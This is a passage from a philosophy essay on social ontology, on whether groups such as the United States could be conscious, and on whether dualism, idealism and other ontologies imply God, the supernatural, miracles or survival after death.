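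Searle thinks that collective acceptance requires a special attitude, expressed by saying "we accept", that can't be broken down into attitudes of the form "I accept". Michael Bratman, who studies small groups acting together, tries to do without such attitudes by explaining a shared intention in terms of ordinary individual intentions that fit together and that everyone in the group knows about. On both accounts, the attitudes are in the minds of individual people.

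Brian Epstein objects that social facts depend on much more than attitudes. He separates what makes something an instance of a social category from what sets the category up, which he calls anchoring. A note is a dollar because a certain press printed it, and its printing there matters because of whatever anchors the rules for dollars. Attitudes alone do not settle whether a note is genuine, since a perfect forgery that everyone accepts is still a forgery. Attitudes do not always anchor categories alone either, and Epstein thinks that statutes, court decisions and even regularities in the environment help to anchor legal categories in the United States. Epstein (2014) argues in *How Many Kinds of Glue Hold the Social World Together?* that people have no single method for setting up social categories.

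Searle can accept the point about forgery, because the X in his formula can include where a note came from. The objection is more damaging to John Stuart Mill's view that psychological facts about individuals determine all social facts. But it implies only that social facts also depend on printing presses, paper and court records, which every ontology already has to account for.

Mill was an individualist: he thought that facts about individual people determine the social facts. Holists think that societies are in some sense basic. The sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that social facts constrain individuals from outside. For example, nobody selling pounds after the devaluation could choose the old rate, but other people's behaviour is enough to explain that constraint. A better argument for holism is that individuals could not have many of their thoughts without society, since nobody could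 intend to devalue a currency without having learned about money from others. This makes it hard to describe people in purely non-social terms, but it does not make society a further basic ingredient.

The *Social Ontology* entry questions whether a dualism of individuals and societies, like Descartes's dualism of bodies and minds, could be plausible, partly because there is no social equivalent of a zombie. It is very hard to conceive of a world where Britain did not devalue the pound in 1967 but the people, thoughts, actions, objects and history were exactly the same as in ours.

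### A committee that disagrees with its members

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents with attitudes of their own. A simple vote shows why a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members. Suppose three officials have to decide whether to devalue their currency, and all agree that they should do so if and only if the trade deficit will last and a devaluation would reduce it.

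| | Will the deficit last? | Would a devaluation reduce it? | Should we devalue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Official A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Official B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Official C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each official's views are consistent, the majority views are not, because a majority accepts each of the two reasons for devaluing and a majority also opposes devaluing. If the committee has to explain its policy to parliament, it cannot simply report all three majority views. It could instead vote only on the two reasons and let the conclusion follow. The committee would then devalue, even though two of its three members think it should not.

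List and Pettit are functionalists about agency. They think a group has beliefs and aims if its organization plays the role that beliefs and aims play in an individual, and they describe such groups as having "minds of their own". The committee's decision depends on the voting procedure and on what members think about the reasons, not on what most of them think about devaluing. Anyone who knew both could work out the decision, so the group's mind is only weakly emergent. Materialists therefore have no reason to deny that it exists, and dualists don't need to attribute a soul to the group.

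### The pound in each ontology

If social facts depend on people, their attitudes and their surroundings, each ontology can account for the pound by accounting for those.

| Ontology | What carries people's attitudes to the pound | What makes them act on the devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Materialism | Brain states, or whatever plays the same role | Physical events in brains, banks and telephone lines |
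| Dualism with interaction | Immaterial minds, or non-physical properties of brains | Mental and physical events together |
| Epiphenomenalism | Brain states, with experiences alongside | Physical events alone |
| Neutral monism | Neutral elements, grouped as minds | The same elements, which also belong to physical groups |
| Idealism | Human minds, which may belong to a cosmic one | Other mental events, including God's in Berkeley's version |
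| Tegmark's hypothesis | Parts of an unchanging mathematical structure | Regular connections between parts, which look like causes from inside |
| Informational ontologies | Patterns of information | Earlier patterns of information |

Most explanations of social events are the same under every ontology. Before a devaluation, currency dealers often sell because they expect the price to fall, and their selling drains the government's reserves and makes a devaluation more likely. This explanation includes no account of what an expectation ultimately is. Gresham's law likewise holds for both of Fodor's examples of money, shell beads and cheques, and would presumably hold whether they consisted of matter, experience or bits. Even Malebranche, who thought that God causes every bodily movement, could have made the same forecasts as a materialist.

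Epiphenomenalism changes some explanations. An epiphenomenalist can say that dealers' expectations caused them to sell, if an expectation is a brain state with the right role, but must deny that the fear they felt made any difference. The same goes for any felt intention of the people who founded the Bank of England. A zombie Britain would have devalued its pound on the same evening. The zombies' banknotes would be money if accepting a rule is just a matter of functional role. But Robert Rupert holds that only beings with experiences can really believe or intend anything. If he is right, zombies do not accept any rules, and on Searle's theory their notes would not be money, even though they would circulate exactly as money does. No economist could detect the difference, so economics seems to need only the functional kind of acceptance.

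Some idealists have a different problem, because money requires a shared world. A buyer and a seller must be dealing with the same banknote, and each must know that the other knows what it is. Berkeley's God can make their experiences match, but Mill has only separate sets of possible sensations. Lewis explained coordination by people's preferences, but on Mill's view it depends on a deeper coordination between these sets, which nothing explains. In algorithmic idealism, an observer can predict that shopkeepers will go on taking pounds, but it does not follow that the shopkeepers expect anything, and Lewis's second condition requires that they do.

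Idealists who believe in a mental world that exists unobserved do not have this difficulty, since the banknote is there for both people. But those who say that every person is identical to a single cosmic subject must explain how that subject can buy something from itself. Trade depends on the buyer and seller having different goods and different information. Cosmic idealists can attribute these differences to whatever divides the cosmic mind into people, but this division is what their theory most needs to explain.

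Edmund Husserl argued that even perceiving an ordinary object involves taking for granted that other people could perceive it too. On this view, the objective world has to be explained in terms of a community of minds, so money is less unusual in depending on one than it seems. But the explanation requires other minds to exist, and taking them for granted does not guarantee that they do.

### Whether the United States is conscious

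List and Pettit's groups have beliefs and aims, but most people assume that they feel nothing. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists have no good reason for this assumption. In outline:

1. Rabbits are conscious, so consciousness does not require great intelligence.
2. Aliens who behaved much as people do would be conscious, even if their bodies worked quite differently.
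3. Some of these aliens could have minds spread over separate parts, so consciousness does not require a single connected body.
4. The United States has the features that materialists usually think make rabbits and such aliens conscious.
5. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

Schwitzgebel supports the third step with two imaginary species. Supersquids have brains spread across a thousand detachable limbs, which exchange light signals while they hunt in different parts of the sea. Antheads look like woolly mammoths and enjoy Shakespeare, but instead of neurons they have ten million insects in their heads and humps, none of which understands Shakespeare. If the antheads learned English and made friends with people, almost everyone would consider them conscious.

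For the fourth step, he compares the amount of information that neurons and citizens exchange. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or about 10¹⁴ connections in total. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, but each eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If one three-hundredth of what these cells respond to comes from other people's actions, the total is again 10¹⁴. The country also uses information to pursue goals and to monitor itself. It feeds its population, responds to attacks, takes a census and tells other countries its position, and it could devalue the dollar to protect its reserves.

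One reply is that nothing conscious can have conscious parts, as Putnam stipulated and Tononi's integrated information theory implies. Schwitzgebel objects that, on Tononi's theory, a large enough election might integrate more information than any voter's brain. One more postal vote could then make every voter lose consciousness, although they would all go on talking as before. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposes a narrower principle, which denies consciousness to a group only if its conscious members are related to the whole in a certain functional way. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel answers that this principle is ad hoc, might not exclude every existing group, and makes a group's consciousness depend on details of how its members work inside.

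Fred Dretske suggested that a country's representations, like a thermometer's, depend on what people mean by them. But citizens are parts of their country, unlike a thermometer's users, who are outside it. Daniel Dennett thought that calling the United States conscious would be misleading because it is so unlike a person. Schwitzgebel agrees that nobody should assume that an angry country feels anything like an angry person, but this does not show that the country feels nothing. Andy Clark has argued that human consciousness needs fast, synchronized activity among neurons. If every conscious being needed such activity, aliens who thought slowly could not be conscious, however intelligent they were.

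A more promising suggestion, which Chalmers made but did not endorse, is that the United States may be intelligent mainly because its citizens are, and only slightly because of how they interact. The three officials illustrate this, since they do nearly all the thinking about the deficit and the voting procedure adds one short inference. Schwitzgebel replies that parts of a rabbit's brain may likewise do most of the processing needed to spot a snake and then pass on the result. His reply shows that the suggestion needs more detail, but a part that detects snakes still differs greatly from a part that understands the whole country's economic policy.

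A functionalist can also object that the fourth step describes the relevant features too loosely. Nobody has shown that the United States has a state with the causal role that functionalists identify with pain. But the more detail functionalists require, the harder it becomes to count octopuses and unfamiliar aliens as conscious, and being able to count them was the main reason for preferring functionalism to the identity theory. An identity theorist can exclude the United States more easily by saying that consciousness requires neurons connected in the usual way, but this also excludes the supersquids and antheads.

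Schwitzgebel (2012) announced the argument in *New Paper in Draft* and left open whether to accept its conclusion, reject materialism, look for a better account of consciousness or distrust this kind of metaphysics altogether. Looking for a better account seems the most reasonable response, because materialists do not yet know which features of brains matter for consciousness. If a country has the features on a rough list, that is weak evidence that it feels anything.

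Rejecting materialism does not necessarily avoid the conclusion that the United States is conscious. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance also makes consciousness depend on functional organization, so he too has to explain what the United States lacks if it is not conscious. Descartes could say that God has not given it a soul, though nothing in its behaviour would confirm this. Kastrup restricts separate minds to living things, which seems to exclude countries, but Schwitzgebel points out that the United States takes in food, repairs itself and came into existence by splitting off from Great Britain, much as a cell divides.

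## Whether any of these ontologies requires a supernatural realm

Descartes could appeal to God to explain why a person has a soul and a country does not. Many people assume that anyone who rejects materialism must believe in something similar. Whether they are right depends partly on the meaning of "supernatural", which philosophers dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even "naturalism", the usual name for the denial of the supernatural, has no precise meaning. Few philosophers like to call themselves non-naturalists, so people with very different views call themselves naturalists.

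### Three meanings of "supernatural"

The philosopher of religion Paul Draper defines naturalism as the hypothesis that the natural world is "a closed system", meaning that nothing outside it affects it. Augustine adopts this definition in *Nontheism Naturalism*. On this view, something is supernatural if it is outside nature and can act on it, like a god who parts a sea. Numbers are compatible with naturalism in this sense because they have no effects.

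Whether a mind counts as supernatural depends on what "nature" means. Draper (*In Defense of Sensible Naturalism*, 2007) argues that pains are irreducibly "first-person", because only the person in pain knows of it by feeling it. But he also thinks that pains can be natural states of brains and have effects. If "nature" meant only what physicists describe, a dualist who believes that mind and body interact would have to call every deliberate arm movement a supernatural event.

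In *Defining the Supernatural* (2007), the historian Richard Carrier defines the supernatural as the irreducibly mental. He describes a god, loosely based on Stoic theology, whose body is a fine material that fills the universe. This god would know and control nearly everything, but it would be natural if all its thoughts came from the mindless interaction of particles. A ghost with a brain of dark matter would also be natural, while one that could think without any working parts would be supernatural. Carrier rejects the definition of "supernatural" as "untestable", because scientists could easily test someone who claimed to move objects by will alone.

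A third definition, from Armstrong's 1982 lecture *Metaphysics and Supervenience*, equates naturalism with the view that the world of space and time is all there is. Belief in God or the soul conflicts with this, and so does belief in numbers that exist outside space and time. Donaldson (2020) remarks that zero can't be found in India, even though people say it was discovered there. Few people would call zero supernatural, so philosophers usually call such things "non-natural" instead.

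The table applies the three definitions to the six ontologies. Like Draper, it counts experiences as part of nature if they obey laws.

| Ontology | Outside the causal order but acting on it? | Irreducibly mental? | Outside space and time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Materialism** | No | No | No, leaving numbers aside |
| **Dualism** | Only if minds act from outside the lawful order | Yes, by definition | Descartes's minds are outside space but not time; Chalmers's experiences need not be outside either |
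| **Idealism** | Only in versions like Berkeley's, in which God causes sensations | Yes, by definition | Only in some versions, such as those in the tradition of Plato |
| **Neutral monism** | No | No, if the elements really are neutral | No |
| **Mathematical universe** | No, since nothing acts on the structure | No, if experience is part of the structure | Yes, since space and time are parts of the structure |
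| **Informational ontologies** | No | Only if the information consists of experiences | Perhaps, since Wheeler derives space and time from bits |

Dualism and idealism count as supernatural on Carrier's definition because both say that something mental is fundamental. This follows from the meanings of the words and does not show that gods or ghosts exist. If idealists are right that a table leg is entirely mental, the definition has the odd consequence that the table leg is as supernatural as a ghost.

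Carrier's wording could count some dualists as naturalists. He says that if naturalism is true, non-mental things entirely cause every mental thing, and every mental thing can be reduced to non-mental things. Under Chalmers's psychophysical laws, brains cause pains that cannot be reduced to anything physical, which fits the first claim but not the second. Elsewhere, Carrier lists "emergent qualia dualism" as a kind of naturalism, so he may require only that minds depend causally on matter.

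Stephen Maitzen proposes a similar definition based on purposes, on which naturalism is true if everything that has a purpose arises from things that have none. Carrier accepts this as an improvement. In his example, water that runs downhill simply because it wants to would be supernatural, unless the desire came from tiny machines inside it. On Maitzen's definition, a world with basic feelings but no basic purposes would be natural, so some forms of dualism and idealism would be compatible with naturalism, although Berkeley's God would still be supernatural.

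Tegmark identifies the physical world with a mathematical structure. The structure as a whole is outside space and time, although parts of it, such as a table leg, are located in both. Calling the structure supernatural is misleading because it is not a second realm beyond the physical world.

Raleigh (2024), in *The Emptiness of Naturalism*, concludes that disputes about what counts as natural are merely verbal. If scientists proved that ghosts exist, one person might say that nature includes ghosts, and another that there is more to reality than nature, but they could still agree about what ghosts are and do. Likewise, Chalmers could have called his theory "non-naturalist dualism" without changing anything it says about the world. Raleigh seems to be right about the label. But people who ask whether dualism is supernatural often want to know whether accepting it commits them to a god, life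 after death or miracles, and those questions are not verbal.

### What each ontology entails and what it permits

An ontology entails that there is a god if it could not be true without one, and permits a god if it is compatible with one. The philosopher Elliott Sober makes the same distinction about evolutionary theory in *From a biological point of view and then some*, an interview with Marshall. The theory permits a God who once or twice caused a useful mutation that nobody could detect, but Sober thinks there is no evidence that this ever happened.

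None of the six ontologies entails a god by its central claim alone. Dualism, for instance, leads to God only with the added claim that a bodiless mind created the physical world. The classical Samkhya philosophers of India were dualists who did not believe in a creator.

Idealists don't need a god either. David Hume, whom Meixner classifies as an idealist, thought that the world consists of impressions and ideas, without even a lasting human self to have them. Cosmic idealists believe in a universal mind, but a mind that only follows the equations of physics has no plans and does not care about anyone. To make it a god, they would have to add purposes, and probably the power to act on them. Kastrup's claim that living things are dissociated parts of one consciousness does not imply an "omniscient, omnipresent and omnipotent agency", although Carrier quotes him as finding evidence for one.

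Materialism rules out an immaterial god but permits a physical one like Carrier's. To include a god, neutral monists would have to add a group of elements that formed a divine mind. Tegmark's multiverse might include a structure with a very powerful being, but that being could not have created our universe and could not answer prayers here, because separate structures do not affect one another. Wheeler would need an observer who did not depend on bits, but he hoped to explain observers and the physical world in terms of each other, with nothing outside that circle.

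Even if Descartes's argument from disembodiment works, a dualist who believes in survival after death must also claim that the mind does continue after death and is still the same person's mind. Chalmers's laws make survival less likely, because they tie experience to an organization that death destroys. They would permit survival if someone rebuilt that organization in another material, but so would functionalism, and in both cases it is unclear whether the result would be the same person or a copy.

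Cosmic idealists can say that the universal mind outlives everyone, but it does not follow that a dead person's memories or point of view continue. To claim that a person survives death, a neutral monist would have to add that the elements of a mind stay together without the body. In Tegmark's mathematical structure, a person's life is always there, but it still has a last moment. A pattern of information would survive only if something preserved it.

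Belief in immortality does not require belief in God. The British idealist J. M. E. McTaggart (1866–1925) thought that reality consists of immortal selves and that there is no God. He based this view on idealism together with further arguments, including one that time is unreal.

A miracle is usually understood as an exception to the laws of nature that a god causes. If a human mind acts on neurons according to its own laws, its action is no more a miracle than magnetism is, so a dualist who believes in miracles has to add an agent whom the laws do not bind. Materialism is a claim only about what exists, so it permits an unexplained exception to the laws but not an immaterial God who causes one. Berkeley's system comes closest to implying miracles, because its laws of nature are only rules that God follows, but it implies them only if one adds that God sometimes breaks those rules.

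Carrier argues that we might expect a fundamentally mental world to behave like a dream or a cartoon, whereas in our world thoughts affect things only through physical machinery. This is a fair objection to idealists who claim to predict the order of nature. Realist idealists avoid it by taking the structure of the basic experiences from physics, but then their theory gives no more reason to expect miracles than materialism does.

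### Replacing God in the older systems

Malebranche, Leibniz and Berkeley each give God a role that nothing else in their systems can fill. For Malebranche, God produces the pain when someone stubs a toe. A dualist who does not believe in God can say that a psychophysical law connects the injury with the pain, but Malebranche would have asked what makes the law hold. He thought that a true cause must necessarily produce its effect, and that only the will of an all-powerful being does so. Hume agreed that nobody can observe such a necessary connection in nature. On the usual reading, he concluded that causation in nature is just one kind of event regularly following another. The disadvantage of this view is that nothing explains why pain keeps following injury, and it might stop doing so tomorrow.

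Leibniz's pre-established harmony between mind and body would be an enormous coincidence if God had not arranged it. Epiphenomenalists avoid this coincidence because they allow brain states to cause conscious states, which Leibniz did not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. But on their view, nobody arranged for feelings to suit what is happening to the body.

Berkeley's God causes people's sensations and keeps them in order. Mill replaced God with permanent possibilities of sensation, which left that order unexplained. A cosmic mind would explain it, but cosmic idealists must then explain how one mind divides into many people. Berkeley did not have this problem, because he thought God had created human minds as separate things.

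### The argument from consciousness to God

Replacing God with a law usually means accepting the law without explanation. Richard Swinburne and J. P. Moreland think that God explains the laws connecting brains with experiences better than anything else could. In outline, Moreland's argument runs:

1. Experiences exist and are not physical.
2. Particular kinds of experience regularly accompany particular kinds of brain state.
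3. Something explains why they do.
4. The explanation is either scientific, in terms of natural laws and earlier conditions, or personal, in terms of what someone intended.
5. It is not scientific.
6. So it is personal, and the best candidate for the person is God.

Swinburne supports the fifth step by arguing that successful scientific laws relate quantities such as mass and speed. A taste does not differ from a pain or a thought by a measurable amount, so he expects the connections between brains and experiences to form a very long list that no simple formula can generate. He considers it much simpler to start with God, a single person with unlimited power and knowledge who would have good reason to create conscious beings. In *Reply to Melnyk's Objections*, Goetz and Taliaferro (2007) similarly hold that conscious subjects exist fundamentally because conscious life and free will are good.

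Unlike Chalmers's dualism, this argument offers an answer to William James's question of why burns hurt. A creator who cared about animals might connect pain with injury so that they protect themselves. But pain can protect an animal only if it affects what the animal does, and then James's own answer, natural selection, is enough to explain the connection. A good creator would also need a reason for pain that protects nobody, such as the pain of a dying animal that cannot escape.

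Materialists reject the first step. Melnyk (2007), for example, maintains in *Naturalism, Free Choices, And Conscious Experiences* that the human mind is material and that naturalists can account for conscious experience. Other critics accept that experiences are not physical but reject the third step. Chalmers, for instance, treats psychophysical laws as basic. Theists also have to accept a basic connection between something mental and something physical if God creates matter just by willing it. Replacing a very long list of such connections with this one would be progress, but nobody knows whether the list is that long, and Chalmers hopes a few simple laws will be enough.

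God's existence also would not lead us to expect the connections we find between minds and brains. God could have given people minds that did not depend on brains, and Jeffery Jay Lowder has used the fact that ours do as evidence for naturalism. Theists can answer that God wanted creatures with bodies that could affect one another. That is possible, but each extra claim about what God wanted makes the explanation less simple, and simplicity was supposed to be its main advantage.

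Moreland also has to defend the claim that brain states could have occurred without the experiences that accompany them. If the two necessarily occurred together, God would not be needed to connect them. In *God and the Argument from Consciousness*, Moreland responds to a critic named Lim, who argues that the claim leads to epiphenomenalism, which Moreland rejects. If a zombie would behave exactly as a person does, experience seems to make no difference. Moreland replies that many people have believed both that mind and brain could each exist without the other and that the mind affects the body. His position is consistent, since something else could have the effects in a zombie that pain has in a person. But if pain is to have an effect of its own, he has to give up causal closure.

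In *Oppy on the Argument from Consciousness*, Moreland concedes to the philosopher Graham Oppy that God could be the best explanation of consciousness even if theism were a worse theory than naturalism overall. That seems right, but it means that the argument from consciousness can provide only part of a case for God. It may give some support to theism for a dualist who doubts that there are simple psychophysical laws, but very little for anyone else.

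### Religious materialists and rebirth without a soul

Some religious believers are materialists. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes held that everything real is a body, and that the phrase "incorporeal substance" is self-contradictory. He later said openly that God is a body too. He thought that no soul survives death, but that God will resurrect the dead. Many of his contemporaries suspected him of atheism.

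Peter van Inwagen, a present-day Christian philosopher, is a materialist about human beings but believes that God is immaterial. His view of human beings makes resurrection hard to explain. Suppose some monks claim to have a manuscript that St Augustine wrote, and say that it burned in 457 and God re-created it the next year. Van Inwagen thinks the re-created manuscript could only be a copy, because Augustine never touched it. In the same way, if God reassembled a dead person's atoms, the result would be a copy of the person.

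In 1978 van Inwagen suggested that God might secretly remove each person's body, or at least the essential part of it, at the moment of death and leave a replica in its place. He meant only to prove that materialists can consistently believe in resurrection. The suggestion does seem to prove that, but it is hard to believe that God actually replaces bodies with replicas.

Some people keep a religious attitude without expecting anything from beyond nature. *Theology and Naturalism* (2023), in the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, describes religious naturalists, who respond to the natural world itself with reverence and awe.

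Most Buddhist philosophers have believed in rebirth but denied that anyone has a soul. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, an ancient dialogue, the monk Nagasena compares rebirth to lighting one lamp from another. The first flame causes the second, but nothing passes from one lamp to the other. On this view, a person is a series of mental and bodily events, and the last mental event in one life helps cause the first in the next. People's actions affect their later lives through karma, which works without a divine judge.

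Rebirth of this kind requires neither a soul nor a creator, but it is hard to combine with materialism. If experiences are brain processes, the series ends when the brain stops working. The seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakirti argued against Indian materialists that matter alone cannot produce a mental event, so a baby's first mental event must come from an earlier one. Even if he was right, rebirth also requires a causal connection between a dying person and an embryo that may be far away. If that connection is lawful, rebirth is natural on Draper's definition. It is supernatural on Carrier's, because the mental events do not come from anything non-mental.
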